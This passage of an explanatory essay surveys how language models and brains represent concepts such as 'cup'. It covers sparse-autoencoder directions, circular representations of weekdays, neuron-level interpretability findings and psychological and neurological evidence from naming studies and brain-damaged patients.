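Chanin and colleagues then studied how Google's model Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words. One direction seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive for the word "short", and a direction for "short" was active instead. The "short" direction pointed towards "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the main direction did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" direction strongly reduced the model's preference for the right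 letter. After they removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off had no significant effect.

The same thing happened in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Simple probes trained on labelled examples recognised first letters better than any of the public Gemma dictionaries. The missed cases look arbitrary, which is a serious defect if someone wants to use a direction to detect deception. But the defect is in the dictionary, because the model did have a usable direction. A probe could still read "starts with S" from the model's pattern for "short".

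### There may be no final list

If dictionaries converged on the same directions as they grew, researchers could call those directions the model's concepts. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller dictionaries were missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had nothing similar.

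Other directions in the larger dictionaries were variations on directions in the smaller ones. Sometimes one direction splits into several. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one direction for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Directions can also combine. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six directions, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The penalty favours the larger dictionary's approach, even though the nine directions add no information about a single object.

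Leask and colleagues tested whether directions have parts by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first one. The second autoencoder had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each original. The direction for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts correctly picked the original from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

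However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions. The rest may be noise or whatever is specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also treat combined directions such as "blue square" as an undesirable effect of the penalty. That conclusion is premature, because a model might use some combined directions to keep track of which object has which colour.

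Some researchers advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one for the task. A small dictionary might have one direction for cups and mugs, a larger one a direction for cups alone, and a still larger one separate directions for teacups and paper cups. All of these could be accurate. This undermines the idea that a model has a fixed set of symbols that researchers only need to list, but it doesn't show that "cup" lacks a direction.

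Even if a complete list of directions exists, its size is a problem. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million directions had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, most of them so rare that researchers might never be able to isolate them.

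### Concepts that seem to need a circle

Absorption and splitting could both be faults of the tool. But Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the view that a concept is a direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they argued that some concepts need more than one dimension.

Engels and colleagues asked when a representation in several dimensions cannot be broken into simpler ones. It is reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible. They grouped similar autoencoder directions and looked for groups that came close to being irreducible. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months.

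A circle is useful for calculating with days. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7 on a line, two days after Saturday is 8, which isn't a day. On a circle, each day is about 51.4 degrees after the last, so adding two days is a turn of about 102.9 degrees. From Saturday, that turn ends at Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week.

To test whether models used the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the model's representation to the position of a different day on the circle and set everything else in the layer to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore affected the answers, but it wasn't sufficient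 for good ones, since GPT-2 has the circle too and got only 8 of 49.

In layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane was slightly worse for changing answers than one fitted directly to the task. But when the researchers applied each plane in layer 6, the autoencoder's still worked and the fitted one had almost no effect. A group of directions can therefore capture something real even when no single direction is the concept.

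### Rays, rings and spokes

Olah replied that the original statement of the view had conflated two claims. The first was that each concept has a single dimension. The second was that concepts add up and that a longer vector in the same direction represents the same concept more strongly. He thought only the second was essential. Every point on the circle defines a ray from the centre, and moving outwards along the ray for Wednesday means "Wednesday" more strongly. Wednesday is therefore a direction within the plane that represents the day of the week.

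He also suggested testing whether a circle is more than a set of separate directions by checking whether the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had some evidence of this kind, since adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's representation towards the previous or the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested how much that movement matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the day's representation halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along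 a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence was evenly divided between two days, the representation usually stayed near one of them rather than falling between them, and it moved towards the centre, so its length shrank by about a quarter. Olah's second claim, under which a shorter vector means a weaker "Monday", predicts this. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring behaves like seven spokes, which is much closer to seven directions than to a continuous curve. They don't dismiss the circular arrangement, and the order of the days around it may still make the arithmetic work.

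Days are an easy case for this conclusion because there are only seven. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that representations of colours, temperatures, ages and years form smooth curves and surfaces. Autoencoders covered these curves and surfaces with many overlapping directions. Among the directions for years, some responded to a particular decade and others to a particular last digit. Changing just one such direction can push the pattern of activation off the curve, which would explain why this kind of intervention often fails. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the basic unit should be the whole curve or surface.

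They also found that moving gradually between points on a curve changed the model's output smoothly, even for days of the week. But Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes when they intervened near the output and sudden steps when they intervened early, so a smooth output alone doesn't show that the points in between mean anything. They left colour for future work. Cups are more like colours than weekdays, since one can gradually widen a cup until it becomes a bowl. The concept of a cup might then be a region on a surface of vessel shapes.

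### The position in 2026

Most recently, some researchers have doubted that a learned dictionary is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the apparently tangled neurons that motivated sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's own neurons describe its workings as sparsely as autoencoder directions do. Descriptions in terms of neurons may be less simple in large models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

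Much of the direction view would still hold even if single neurons had single meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron they study adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the pattern that passes from layer to layer. Each neuron therefore has its own direction. They found that these ready-made directions steered models about as well as trained ones did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The dispute is therefore largely about which set of directions to use, and whether researchers have to train a second network to find it.

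## Whether local and distributed differ in kind: definitions and measurements

To count the neurons that stand for single concepts, researchers first have to decide what counts as standing for a concept. Psychologists argued about this for brains well before AI researchers argued about it for language models.

### Responding to cups and standing for cups

In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers restates the hypothesis he defended in 2009 that some single neurons code for familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. A cup neuron in his sense may also respond to mugs and bowls, as long as it responds most strongly to cups. The person identifies something as a cup when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. A neuron can therefore respond to more things than it codes for. In the reading model with one unit per word, the input BLUR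 partly activates the unit for "blue", but the unit still stands only for "blue".

In their 2010 reply, Plaut and McClelland complained that Bowers had never defined "codes for". They think his claim makes most sense if it is about where knowledge lies. Without its unit for "time", the reading model no longer treats TIME as a word, although its letter units all still work. The knowledge that TIME is a word therefore lies in the connections of one unit.

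But Bowers's evidence consists mostly of recordings of activity, which don't show where the knowledge is. In one typical study, one neuron out of 850 in monkeys' temporal lobes responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland point out that the neuron may have responded to some feature that many faces outside the set share. To rule this out completely, researchers would have to test the neuron on everything.

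Evidence against cup neurons can be just as inconclusive. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that about 200 neurons in monkeys' visual cortex jointly coded for human faces, and concluded that single cells don't encode individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys didn't know these people, whereas his hypothesis covers only familiar faces. Page also disputes claims that recordings from animal brains are inconsistent with localism. A fair test would need familiar items, many similar items for comparison, and a way to tell whether recognition depends on the neuron.

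### Which things would have a unit

Plaut and McClelland's main objection is that localists can't say which things should have a unit. People recognise many things that they encounter only once, such as a passing car. When Bowers recognised a piece of toast at breakfast, he must have relied on his experience of other pieces of toast.

A localist has to decide how finely to divide toast, which varies in its bread, how brown it is and what is on it. If one unit stands for all toast, or for one variety of it, some further distinction will matter in some situation, and the unit will treat both cases alike. If every piece of toast has its own unit, recognising a new piece will depend on many units together, which Plaut and McClelland don't regard as a local representation.

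Bowers answered a similar example, a tulip on McClelland's dining table. He argued that McClelland needs a unit for that tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and other neurons active at the same time represent the tulip's particular look. On this account, someone might have one unit for cups and another for their favourite cup, but they would need no unit for a stranger's chipped cup, even though they could see the chip.

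This answer keeps the number of units manageable, but it ties them to what a person can identify, which is often a matter of degree. Someone may be able to tell two white cups apart when they are side by side but not an hour later. The localist theory therefore gives little guidance about which units to expect.

Cammarata trained versions of an artificial image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron might represent many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons represented specific cars. If this is typical, which concepts get their own neuron depends partly on the network's size. Two networks could both have a neuron for every concept they represent and still divide crockery into different concepts.

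### The same pattern in different axes

Whether a pattern is local or distributed also depends on the basis, the set of axes in which one describes it. The participation ratio estimates how many units share a pattern's activity:

(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)² / (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + … + xₙ⁴)

If n units are equally active and the rest are silent, the ratio is n. If only one unit is active, it is 1.

Suppose two neurons respond to a cup with the pattern (3, 4). The ratio is (9 + 16)² / (81 + 256), or about 1.85, so both neurons contribute substantially. We can also describe the same pattern using two new axes at right angles, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its value on the first is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and on the second it is −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 0. The pattern is now (5, 0) and the ratio is 1. The representation of the cup has changed from distributed to local, although the network is still in the same state.

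One can always choose axes that make a single pattern local, but the same axes can make several patterns local only if those patterns are at right angles to one another. For example, if the pattern for a mug is (4, 3), the same rotation turns it into (4.8, −1.4), which has a ratio of about 1.17.

Rotation doesn't change how similar the patterns are. The dot product of cup and mug is 24 both before and after the rotation. This helps explain why the two sides in psychology often fail to address each other's arguments. Plaut and McclellandClelland care most about whether a model's patterns have the same similarities as the brain's, and they cite recordings from monkeys in which patterns for pictures of objects form clusters much like those in trained networks. Any rotation would preserve these clusters. Bowers's hypothesis is about individual neurons, so a rotation could make it true or false.

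The ratio can also take any value between 1 and the number of units. By this measure, local and distributed representations differ in degree, and any boundary between them is a convention.

### Why neurons may still be special

If networks only calculated weighted sums, there would be no reason to prefer individual neurons over any other axes for describing a pattern of activity. A unit with weights of 1 and 2 gets an input of 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 from the pattern (3, 4). Rotating the axes so that the pattern becomes (5, 0) changes the weights to 2.2 and 0.4, and the input is still 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 11.

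But networks also apply a nonlinear step to each neuron separately, and the result of that step depends on the choice of axes. A common version replaces negative values with 0, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). In the new axes, (3, −4) is (−1.4, −4.8), and the same step turns it into (0, 0). Rotating that back still gives (0, 0), so the first neuron's value of 3 is lost.

Training can take advantage of this. A network can easily ignore weak evidence of a cup without affecting anything else if cups have their own neuron. The argument applies to the neurons that undergo the nonlinear step, but not to the individual numbers in the stream of activations between a language model's layers, to which each neuron merely adds its contribution.

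Some evidence suggests that trained networks favour these axes. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses network dissection, a 2017 method that matches an image network's channels (units repeated across the picture) to concepts that people marked in the pictures. When researchers rotated the channels, the match became worse. This shows that the original axes match the concepts better than arbitrary ones do, but learned directions might match them better still.

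### One meaning per neuron, one neuron per concept

Even if each neuron has one meaning, several neurons can represent the same concept, just as several children can have the same birth mother.

For example, network dissection matched up to 37 units in one network to the concept "airplane". Even if each of those units represented only "airplane", the concept would have 37 units rather than one.

The reverse is also possible. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If no other neuron responded to either, each concept would have exactly one neuron, but that neuron would have two meanings.

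A researcher could find that every neuron in a model has one clear meaning and still find no neuron for cups. Most of the recent measurements concern the meanings of neurons, so they don't settle how many neurons represent a concept.

### How often strictly local units form

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, tested whether local units appear in networks not designed to have them. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to sort 500 inputs into ten classes. Each input was a string of 500 bits. Members of a class had 1s in the same block of 50 positions and partly random bits elsewhere.

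Gale and colleagues used a strict test for local units. To count as a cup unit, a unit had to have activations for all cups that were separated from its activations for everything else by a gap of at least 0.05. A unit whose activation ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 for cups and never exceeded 0.6 for anything else would pass with a gap of 0.1, but a single bowl with an activation of 0.72 would disqualify it. Units that were reliably less active for one class than for all others also counted as local. Because the researchers could test every input the network had to classify, they largely avoided the problem of the untested face.

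Local units emerged without anyone building them in, and usually made up between 0 and 10% of the hidden units. Very few appeared when the network had one output unit per class. They also became rarer when the researchers erased part of the block that members of a class shared, and disappeared when about 40% of it was gone.

Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step, had the opposite effect. The networks had an average of 18 local units without dropout and 74 with 90% of units switched off. Gale and colleagues suggest that local codes protect against noise. If a fifth of the units are off, a pattern over many units always loses about a fifth of its information, while a single unit is unaffected four times out of five, and duplicate units reduce the risk further. But typical dropout rates are 20 to 50%, and in that range the averages were 16 and 21,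 close to the average without dropout.

The inputs were artificial and contained an obvious shortcut for each class, so the percentages may not carry over to other networks. The test also measures only activity, so it doesn't show that the networks relied on these units to classify anything.

### The neuron findings of 2026

Nobody can test every input to a large language model, so researchers have to judge whether the things a neuron responds to belong together. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", so a neuron that meant "cup" when positive and "Tuesday" when negative would count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

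Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, an Anthropic researcher scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0. That same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the increase. An experiment on Inception v1 is more informative because Cammarata changed the network's architecture but not its size or training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100%.

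Cammarata acknowledges that the estimates for language models depend on how weak an activation one is willing to count and on what one regards as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. This progression makes sense, but whether the neuron has one meaning depends on how one counts meanings.

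In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied less on such judgements. Working with Cammarata on another Qwen model, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching it off.

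The 95% figure is weaker evidence than the 73% figure, because a description such as "Colorado" easily distinguishes passages about Colorado from random text but might not distinguish them from passages about Utah. The 73% figure tests whether the description captures the neuron's effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, not that every neuron means one thing. Other models need more of their neurons. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% increase in error and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%.

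Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. Their technique is related to the one Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

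One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. A researcher who looked only at what activates the neuron would say it has two meanings, because the program and the Gospel writer are unrelated. The difference between what activates the neuron and what it does resembles Bowers's distinction between responding to something and coding for it, if we judge what the neuron codes for by its effect.

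The example also shows a limit of the test. The program and the evangelist share a name, and the neuron contributes that name. A neuron that added "cup" to text about teacups, trophies and American recipes would pass the test as having one meaning, although the word covers several concepts. Since the technique looks for things the model could output, it may also miss contributions that don't correspond to words.

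### Neurons and directions compared

In *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked people to judge whether neurons or learned directions are easier to interpret. They took 80 neurons from the image network ResNet50. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the network's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

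Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did. They then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Someone guessing would be right half the time. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks.

| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for directions |
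|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Contrasting images matched by category where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Natural images combined with synthetic ones | 74.1% | 80.0% |

In the first experiment, people could sometimes choose the right image without knowing what the neuron detects, for example if the strongly activating images all showed fish and the others all showed dogs. The second experiment tried to prevent this by matching the categories. The matching was only partly successful, but the advantage of directions remained. In all three experiments, the advantage grew in deeper layers.

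Colin and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image fell further when they set a direction to zero than when they set a neuron to zero, except in the earliest group of layers. But a direction combines the activity of many neurons, so removing one may just remove more of the pattern. The researchers call their main measure a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can see that images belong together without understanding why.

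People therefore did better with directions than with neurons in this comparison, though they also did much better than chance with neurons. In the language-model tests by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, neurons did worse than trained methods mainly at detecting harmful text. Changing a neuron can be a convenient way to change a model's behaviour even if that neuron misses many examples of a concept. These results also come from different kinds of network, so it would be a mistake to combine them to answer a single question.

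A direction can also have several meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that made a language model perform four tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated task. Both results conflict with the idea that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding vectors combines their concepts. But Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so they show that a model can respond to a direction in complicated ways, not that its own concepts usually work like this.

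Researchers should compare any neuron or direction they find with what the same method finds in an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that change activations can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics appeared to show responses to human emotions. Finding a cup direction in a trained network is weak evidence that the network learned the concept if the same method also finds one in an untrained network.

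### Do single units represent human concepts at all?

Freiesleben doubts that concept neurons represent concepts. In his view, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. Plaut and McClelland similarly distinguished activity from knowledge. Most claims about concept neurons are based only on activity.

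Even that evidence is often weak. Network dissection scores a unit by dividing the area where its activity overlaps with the concept by the total area the two cover. Suppose a cup covers 100 squares of a picture and a unit is active over 60 squares, 40 of them on the cup. The score is 40 / 120, or 33%. According to Freiesleben, the best examples in the 2017 work reached only about 30%, and the threshold for saying that a unit represents a concept was 4%, which an overlap of just seven squares would meet in this picture.

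A low score doesn't always mean that a unit is a poor detector, though. A unit that responded to the handle of every cup would overlap with only a small part of each cup, but it could still detect cups well wherever they are the only things with handles.

Removing single units also had small effects. Freiesleben reports that performance on the relevant class fell by about 8% on average, although in one case it fell by 50%. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make the network only slightly worse at recognising airplanes, but this doesn't follow from the effects of removing single units. If the 37 units are duplicates, removing all of them should have a large effect even though removing one has little, so testing his inference requires removing the whole group.

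He also cites research in which networks sometimes performed better when training discouraged their units from specialising in one class. Networks can therefore do well without concept units, even if some have them.

He also questions whether the concepts are human ones. A network that labels pictures only has to estimate how likely each label is, and it can use any regularity that helps. It might recognise sweaters by a texture that people never notice. Researchers have also made a network label a panda as a gibbon by adding noise that people can't see. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. A unit that is active for every cup in a set of photographs could be responding to the shine of glazed china, and would then miss paper cups and respond to bathroom tiles.

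Freiesleben says he would accept that a network represents human concepts in single units if those units were active for the concepts and removing them eliminated the concepts' role in the network's predictions. Shone and Dunlap's work on language models comes closer to this test than network dissection did, because they switched neurons off. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. By Freiesleben's standard, the fact is represented by the group rather than by any single neuron. But a fact such as who wrote the fourth Gospel involves several concepts, so it may well depend on more neurons than the concept of a cup does.

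## Whether one representation serves every use: evidence from people

The evidence from people comes from studies in which they named drawings, patients who lost some abilities and kept others, and recordings from small samples of nerve cells in people awaiting surgery for epilepsy. None of this matches the ideal experiment, which would record from every nerve cell in someone's brain while they gripped a cup, described it, defined the word and caught a cup in the air.

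### What each view predicts

Behaviour alone separates the views poorly. All of them allow people to think of a cup's weight when lifting it and its colour when describing it, since even a single fixed vector can have operators that read different parts of it. Brain damage and recordings from single cells are better tests:

| View | After brain damage | In recordings from single cells |
|---|---|---|
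| One unit, perhaps with duplicates | Losing the unit and its duplicates ends every use | A few cells respond to cups in every task and stand for nothing else |
| One pattern, with an operator for each task | Damage to the pattern weakens every use, and damage to an operator weakens one | The same cells respond in every task, and each also serves other concepts |
| Assembly around a common core | Damage to the core weakens every use, and damage elsewhere weakens some | Some cells respond in every task, and many others only in certain tasks |
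| Assembly without a core | Any use can fail alone, and no one part is necessary for all of them | No cell responds to cups in every task |

The two middle rows are hard to tell apart. The last row, the strong version of assembly, differs more clearly from the others.

### When a cup becomes a bowl

In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people line drawings of vessels, some about as wide as they were deep and others much wider, and asked them to name each one. He also asked them to imagine the same vessels filled with coffee, filled with mashed potatoes on a dinner table, or holding cut flowers on a shelf. As the vessels got wider, people switched from "cup" to "bowl", but they switched sooner when they imagined mashed potatoes and later when they imagined coffee. The drawings were the same, so the imagined use had changed the name.

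Labov wrote a rule for this. People call a round container a cup if the ratio of its depth to its width differs from 1 by no more than a margin r, where

r = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

Each α is positive if the container has a certain feature and zero if it doesn't. The features include having one handle, being made of something like china, and being used for food, for liquid food and for hot liquid food.

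A vessel 12 cm wide and 7.2 cm deep has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.6, so it counts as a cup only if r is at least 0.4. The amounts added to r here are invented: 0.15 for the handle, 0.1 for the china and 0.1 for each of the three food features. Coffee has all three food features, so r is 0.55. Mashed potato has one, which gives 0.35, and flowers have none, which gives 0.25. The vessel is therefore a cup when it holds coffee but not when it holds mashed potato or flowers.

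The rule stayed the same for coffee and potatoes, and only the input changed. Labov's formula therefore shows how a completely fixed representation could produce his result, which is often cited as evidence that concepts are fluid. Wierzbicka (1984), in *Cups and mugs*, was even more optimistic about fixed meanings. She argued that such ordinary words can be defined, and tried to prove it by writing the definitions. Even a perfect definition would not show what happens in a speaker's head, though, since people could follow the same rule through many different mental processes.

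### Properties that come to mind only sometimes

In experiments published in 1982, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou looked for the parts of a concept that don't depend on context. People read a sentence and then decided as fast as they could whether something in it had a certain property. They took longer to confirm that a roof can be walked on after a sentence about renovating the roof than after one about a repairman's weight making the roof creak. But they took about the same time to confirm that a skunk smells whether or not the sentence was related to smell.

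Barsalou concluded that some properties come to mind whenever people think of a thing, and others only when the context makes them relevant. This is a weak version of assembly, with the reliable properties as the core. A defender of the strong version can fairly reply that equal reaction times don't prove equal representations, and that a skunk's smell may be relevant in nearly every situation where people mention skunks. But this doesn't make the result evidence for the strong version.

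By 1987 Barsalou had become more radical. He and his colleagues had repeatedly asked people how typical things were of their categories, such as how typical a robin is of birds. Earlier researchers had reported agreement of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. According to *Barsalou* (2012), a blogger's notes on his chapter, those figures came from comparing group averages, whereas agreement between two individuals was only about 0.5.

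Both figures can be right, because averaging removes individual differences. If two people's judgements typically correlate at c, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at

nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.5 and n = 10, that is 5 / 5.5, or 0.91. The figure for groups can therefore be high even when the people in them disagree a good deal.

The same person's answers also vary over time. Francis Bellezza had people list members of categories twice, a week apart. Agreement was 0.69 between one person's two lists and 0.44 between lists by different people, so the lists varied within one person, but less than they varied between people.

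Barsalou called stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction". He thought people use part of what they know to construct a concept when they need it. But he measured judgements, which depend on more than the concept. Someone who rates a robin 6 out of 7 as an example of a bird on Monday and 5 on Friday may have changed how they use the scale, or may have been influenced by seeing ducks recently. Lists have the same problem, because someone can forget to mention sparrows without changing what they mean by "bird".

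Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben's findings about spoons are harder to attribute to noise. People judge small spoons to be more typical than large ones, but among wooden spoons they judge the large ones more typical. If people combined "wooden" and "spoon" by changing only the material, the preferred size would stay the same. Something in the mind must connect material with size, presumably through knowledge of cooking. So a concept can't be a list of independent entries, but a network whose weights had learned the connection could still start from the same spoon pattern every time.

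### Gripping without recognising

Brain damage can be used to test whether one use of a representation can survive the loss of another. The most famous patient in this literature, known as D.F., suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Afterwards she could still see colours and fine detail, but could no longer recognise objects by their shape.

In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues gave D.F., a patient with brain damage, rectangular blocks of different widths. When they asked her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap bore little relation to the block. When they asked her to pick it up, her hand opened to suit its width before reaching it, much as a healthy person's does. She also had trouble turning a card to match the angle of a slot, but could post the card through it. Goodale and Milner concluded that the brain has one visual pathway for perceiving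 objects and another for guiding movements towards them.

Thomas Schenk doubted this in 2012. Picking something up, unlike describing it, ends with the fingers touching it, so D.F. might have used touch to correct her grip from one trial to the next. When he used a mirror to show her a block where there was nothing to feel, her grip no longer matched its width. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues then put a real block behind the mirror. This block was always the same width, whatever the visible block looked like, so she could not learn the visible block's width by touch. Her grip still matched that width. It seems that D.F. needed something to grasp at the end of the movement but not feedback about its size, so vision was guiding her hand, though probably less robustly than the first experiments suggested.

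It is less clear what this shows about concepts, because a plain block has no use and the right grip for it depends only on its shape and position. D.F. had more trouble when the task depended on what an object was. Goodale and Milner describe her grasping tools deftly but sometimes by the wrong end, because she often couldn't tell what they were until she held them. A person who wants a drink has to find the cup's handle and know what it is for. D.F.'s case shows that a person can fit a grip to an object without recognizing it, but not that a person can do the same when picking up a cup to drink from it.

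### Naming without using, and using without naming

In 1989, Cynthia Ochipa, Leslie Rothi and Kenneth Heilman described a man who, after a stroke, could name tools but often used them wrongly or chose the wrong one for a job. In 1997, Laurel Buxbaum and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in a patient, D.M., who had lost much factual knowledge about everyday objects but still used them well.

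Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than either case alone, because a single patient might fail one task only because it is harder. If one patient can name objects but not use them, and another shows the reverse, difficulty can't explain both cases.

Naming and using a cup may rely on the same representation of cups even if a person can lose either ability without the other. A brain could keep everything a person knows about cups in one store, with a naming system that turns its contents into words and an action system that turns them into movements. A stroke that destroyed only the naming system would leave the person able to drink from cups but not name them, and one that destroyed only the action system would do the reverse. This perfect double dissociation would show only that each task needs at least one part that the other doesn't.

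D.M. may also have worked out how to use some objects by looking at them. A cup is hollow, open at the top and has a handle at the side, which narrows down its possible uses. John Hodges and colleagues tested this idea in 2000 with patients who had lost conceptual knowledge. The patients could solve mechanical problems with unfamiliar tools but had difficulty using many familiar objects, and they tended to do worse with objects they knew less about. Reasoning from shape can compensate for a lost concept up to a point. It works less well for something like a corkscrew, whose shape doesn't make its purpose obvious to someone who has forgotten what corks are.

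### Losing a thing in every use

To find out whether uses have something in common, researchers have to look for damage that affects all of them. The patients in the study by Hodges and colleagues had semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. According to *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026), these patients still speak fluently and grammatically and remember events relatively well, while their anterior temporal lobes, the front parts of the temporal lobes, waste away.

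Sasha Bozeat and colleagues reported in 2000 that patients did badly with pictures and environmental sounds as well as with words, and that a patient who failed with an item in one test tended to fail with the same item in others. This consistency matters more than the low scores. If the disease damaged several separate representations that happened to lie close together, a patient might lose the word for a kettle, the sound of a trumpet and the use of a corkscrew, but there would be no particular reason for that patient to fail with the kettle in every test.

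The usual explanation is the hub-and-spokes theory. The "spokes" are brain regions that deal with what things look like, how people handle them, the sounds they make and the words for them. The "hub", in the anterior temporal lobes, combines this information into a concept that isn't tied to any one sense. For a cup, visual regions would represent its shape, motor regions would represent the movements of drinking, and the hub would connect them. Researchers have also used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt these lobes in healthy volunteers, who then did worse on tasks that involve meaning but not on comparable tasks that don't.

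The order in which patients lose knowledge helps to show what the hub contains. They typically lose specific knowledge first. They may call a zebra a horse, and later a dog, but still know that it is an animal. If the hub held only a pointer for each concept, losing the pointer for zebras should cut off everything about them at once. If the hub holds overlapping patterns, damage first blurs the differences between zebras and horses, which depend on few connections, while knowledge of what all animals have in common lasts longer. Rogers and McClelland got the same order of loss when they damaged a network similar to Rumelhart's.

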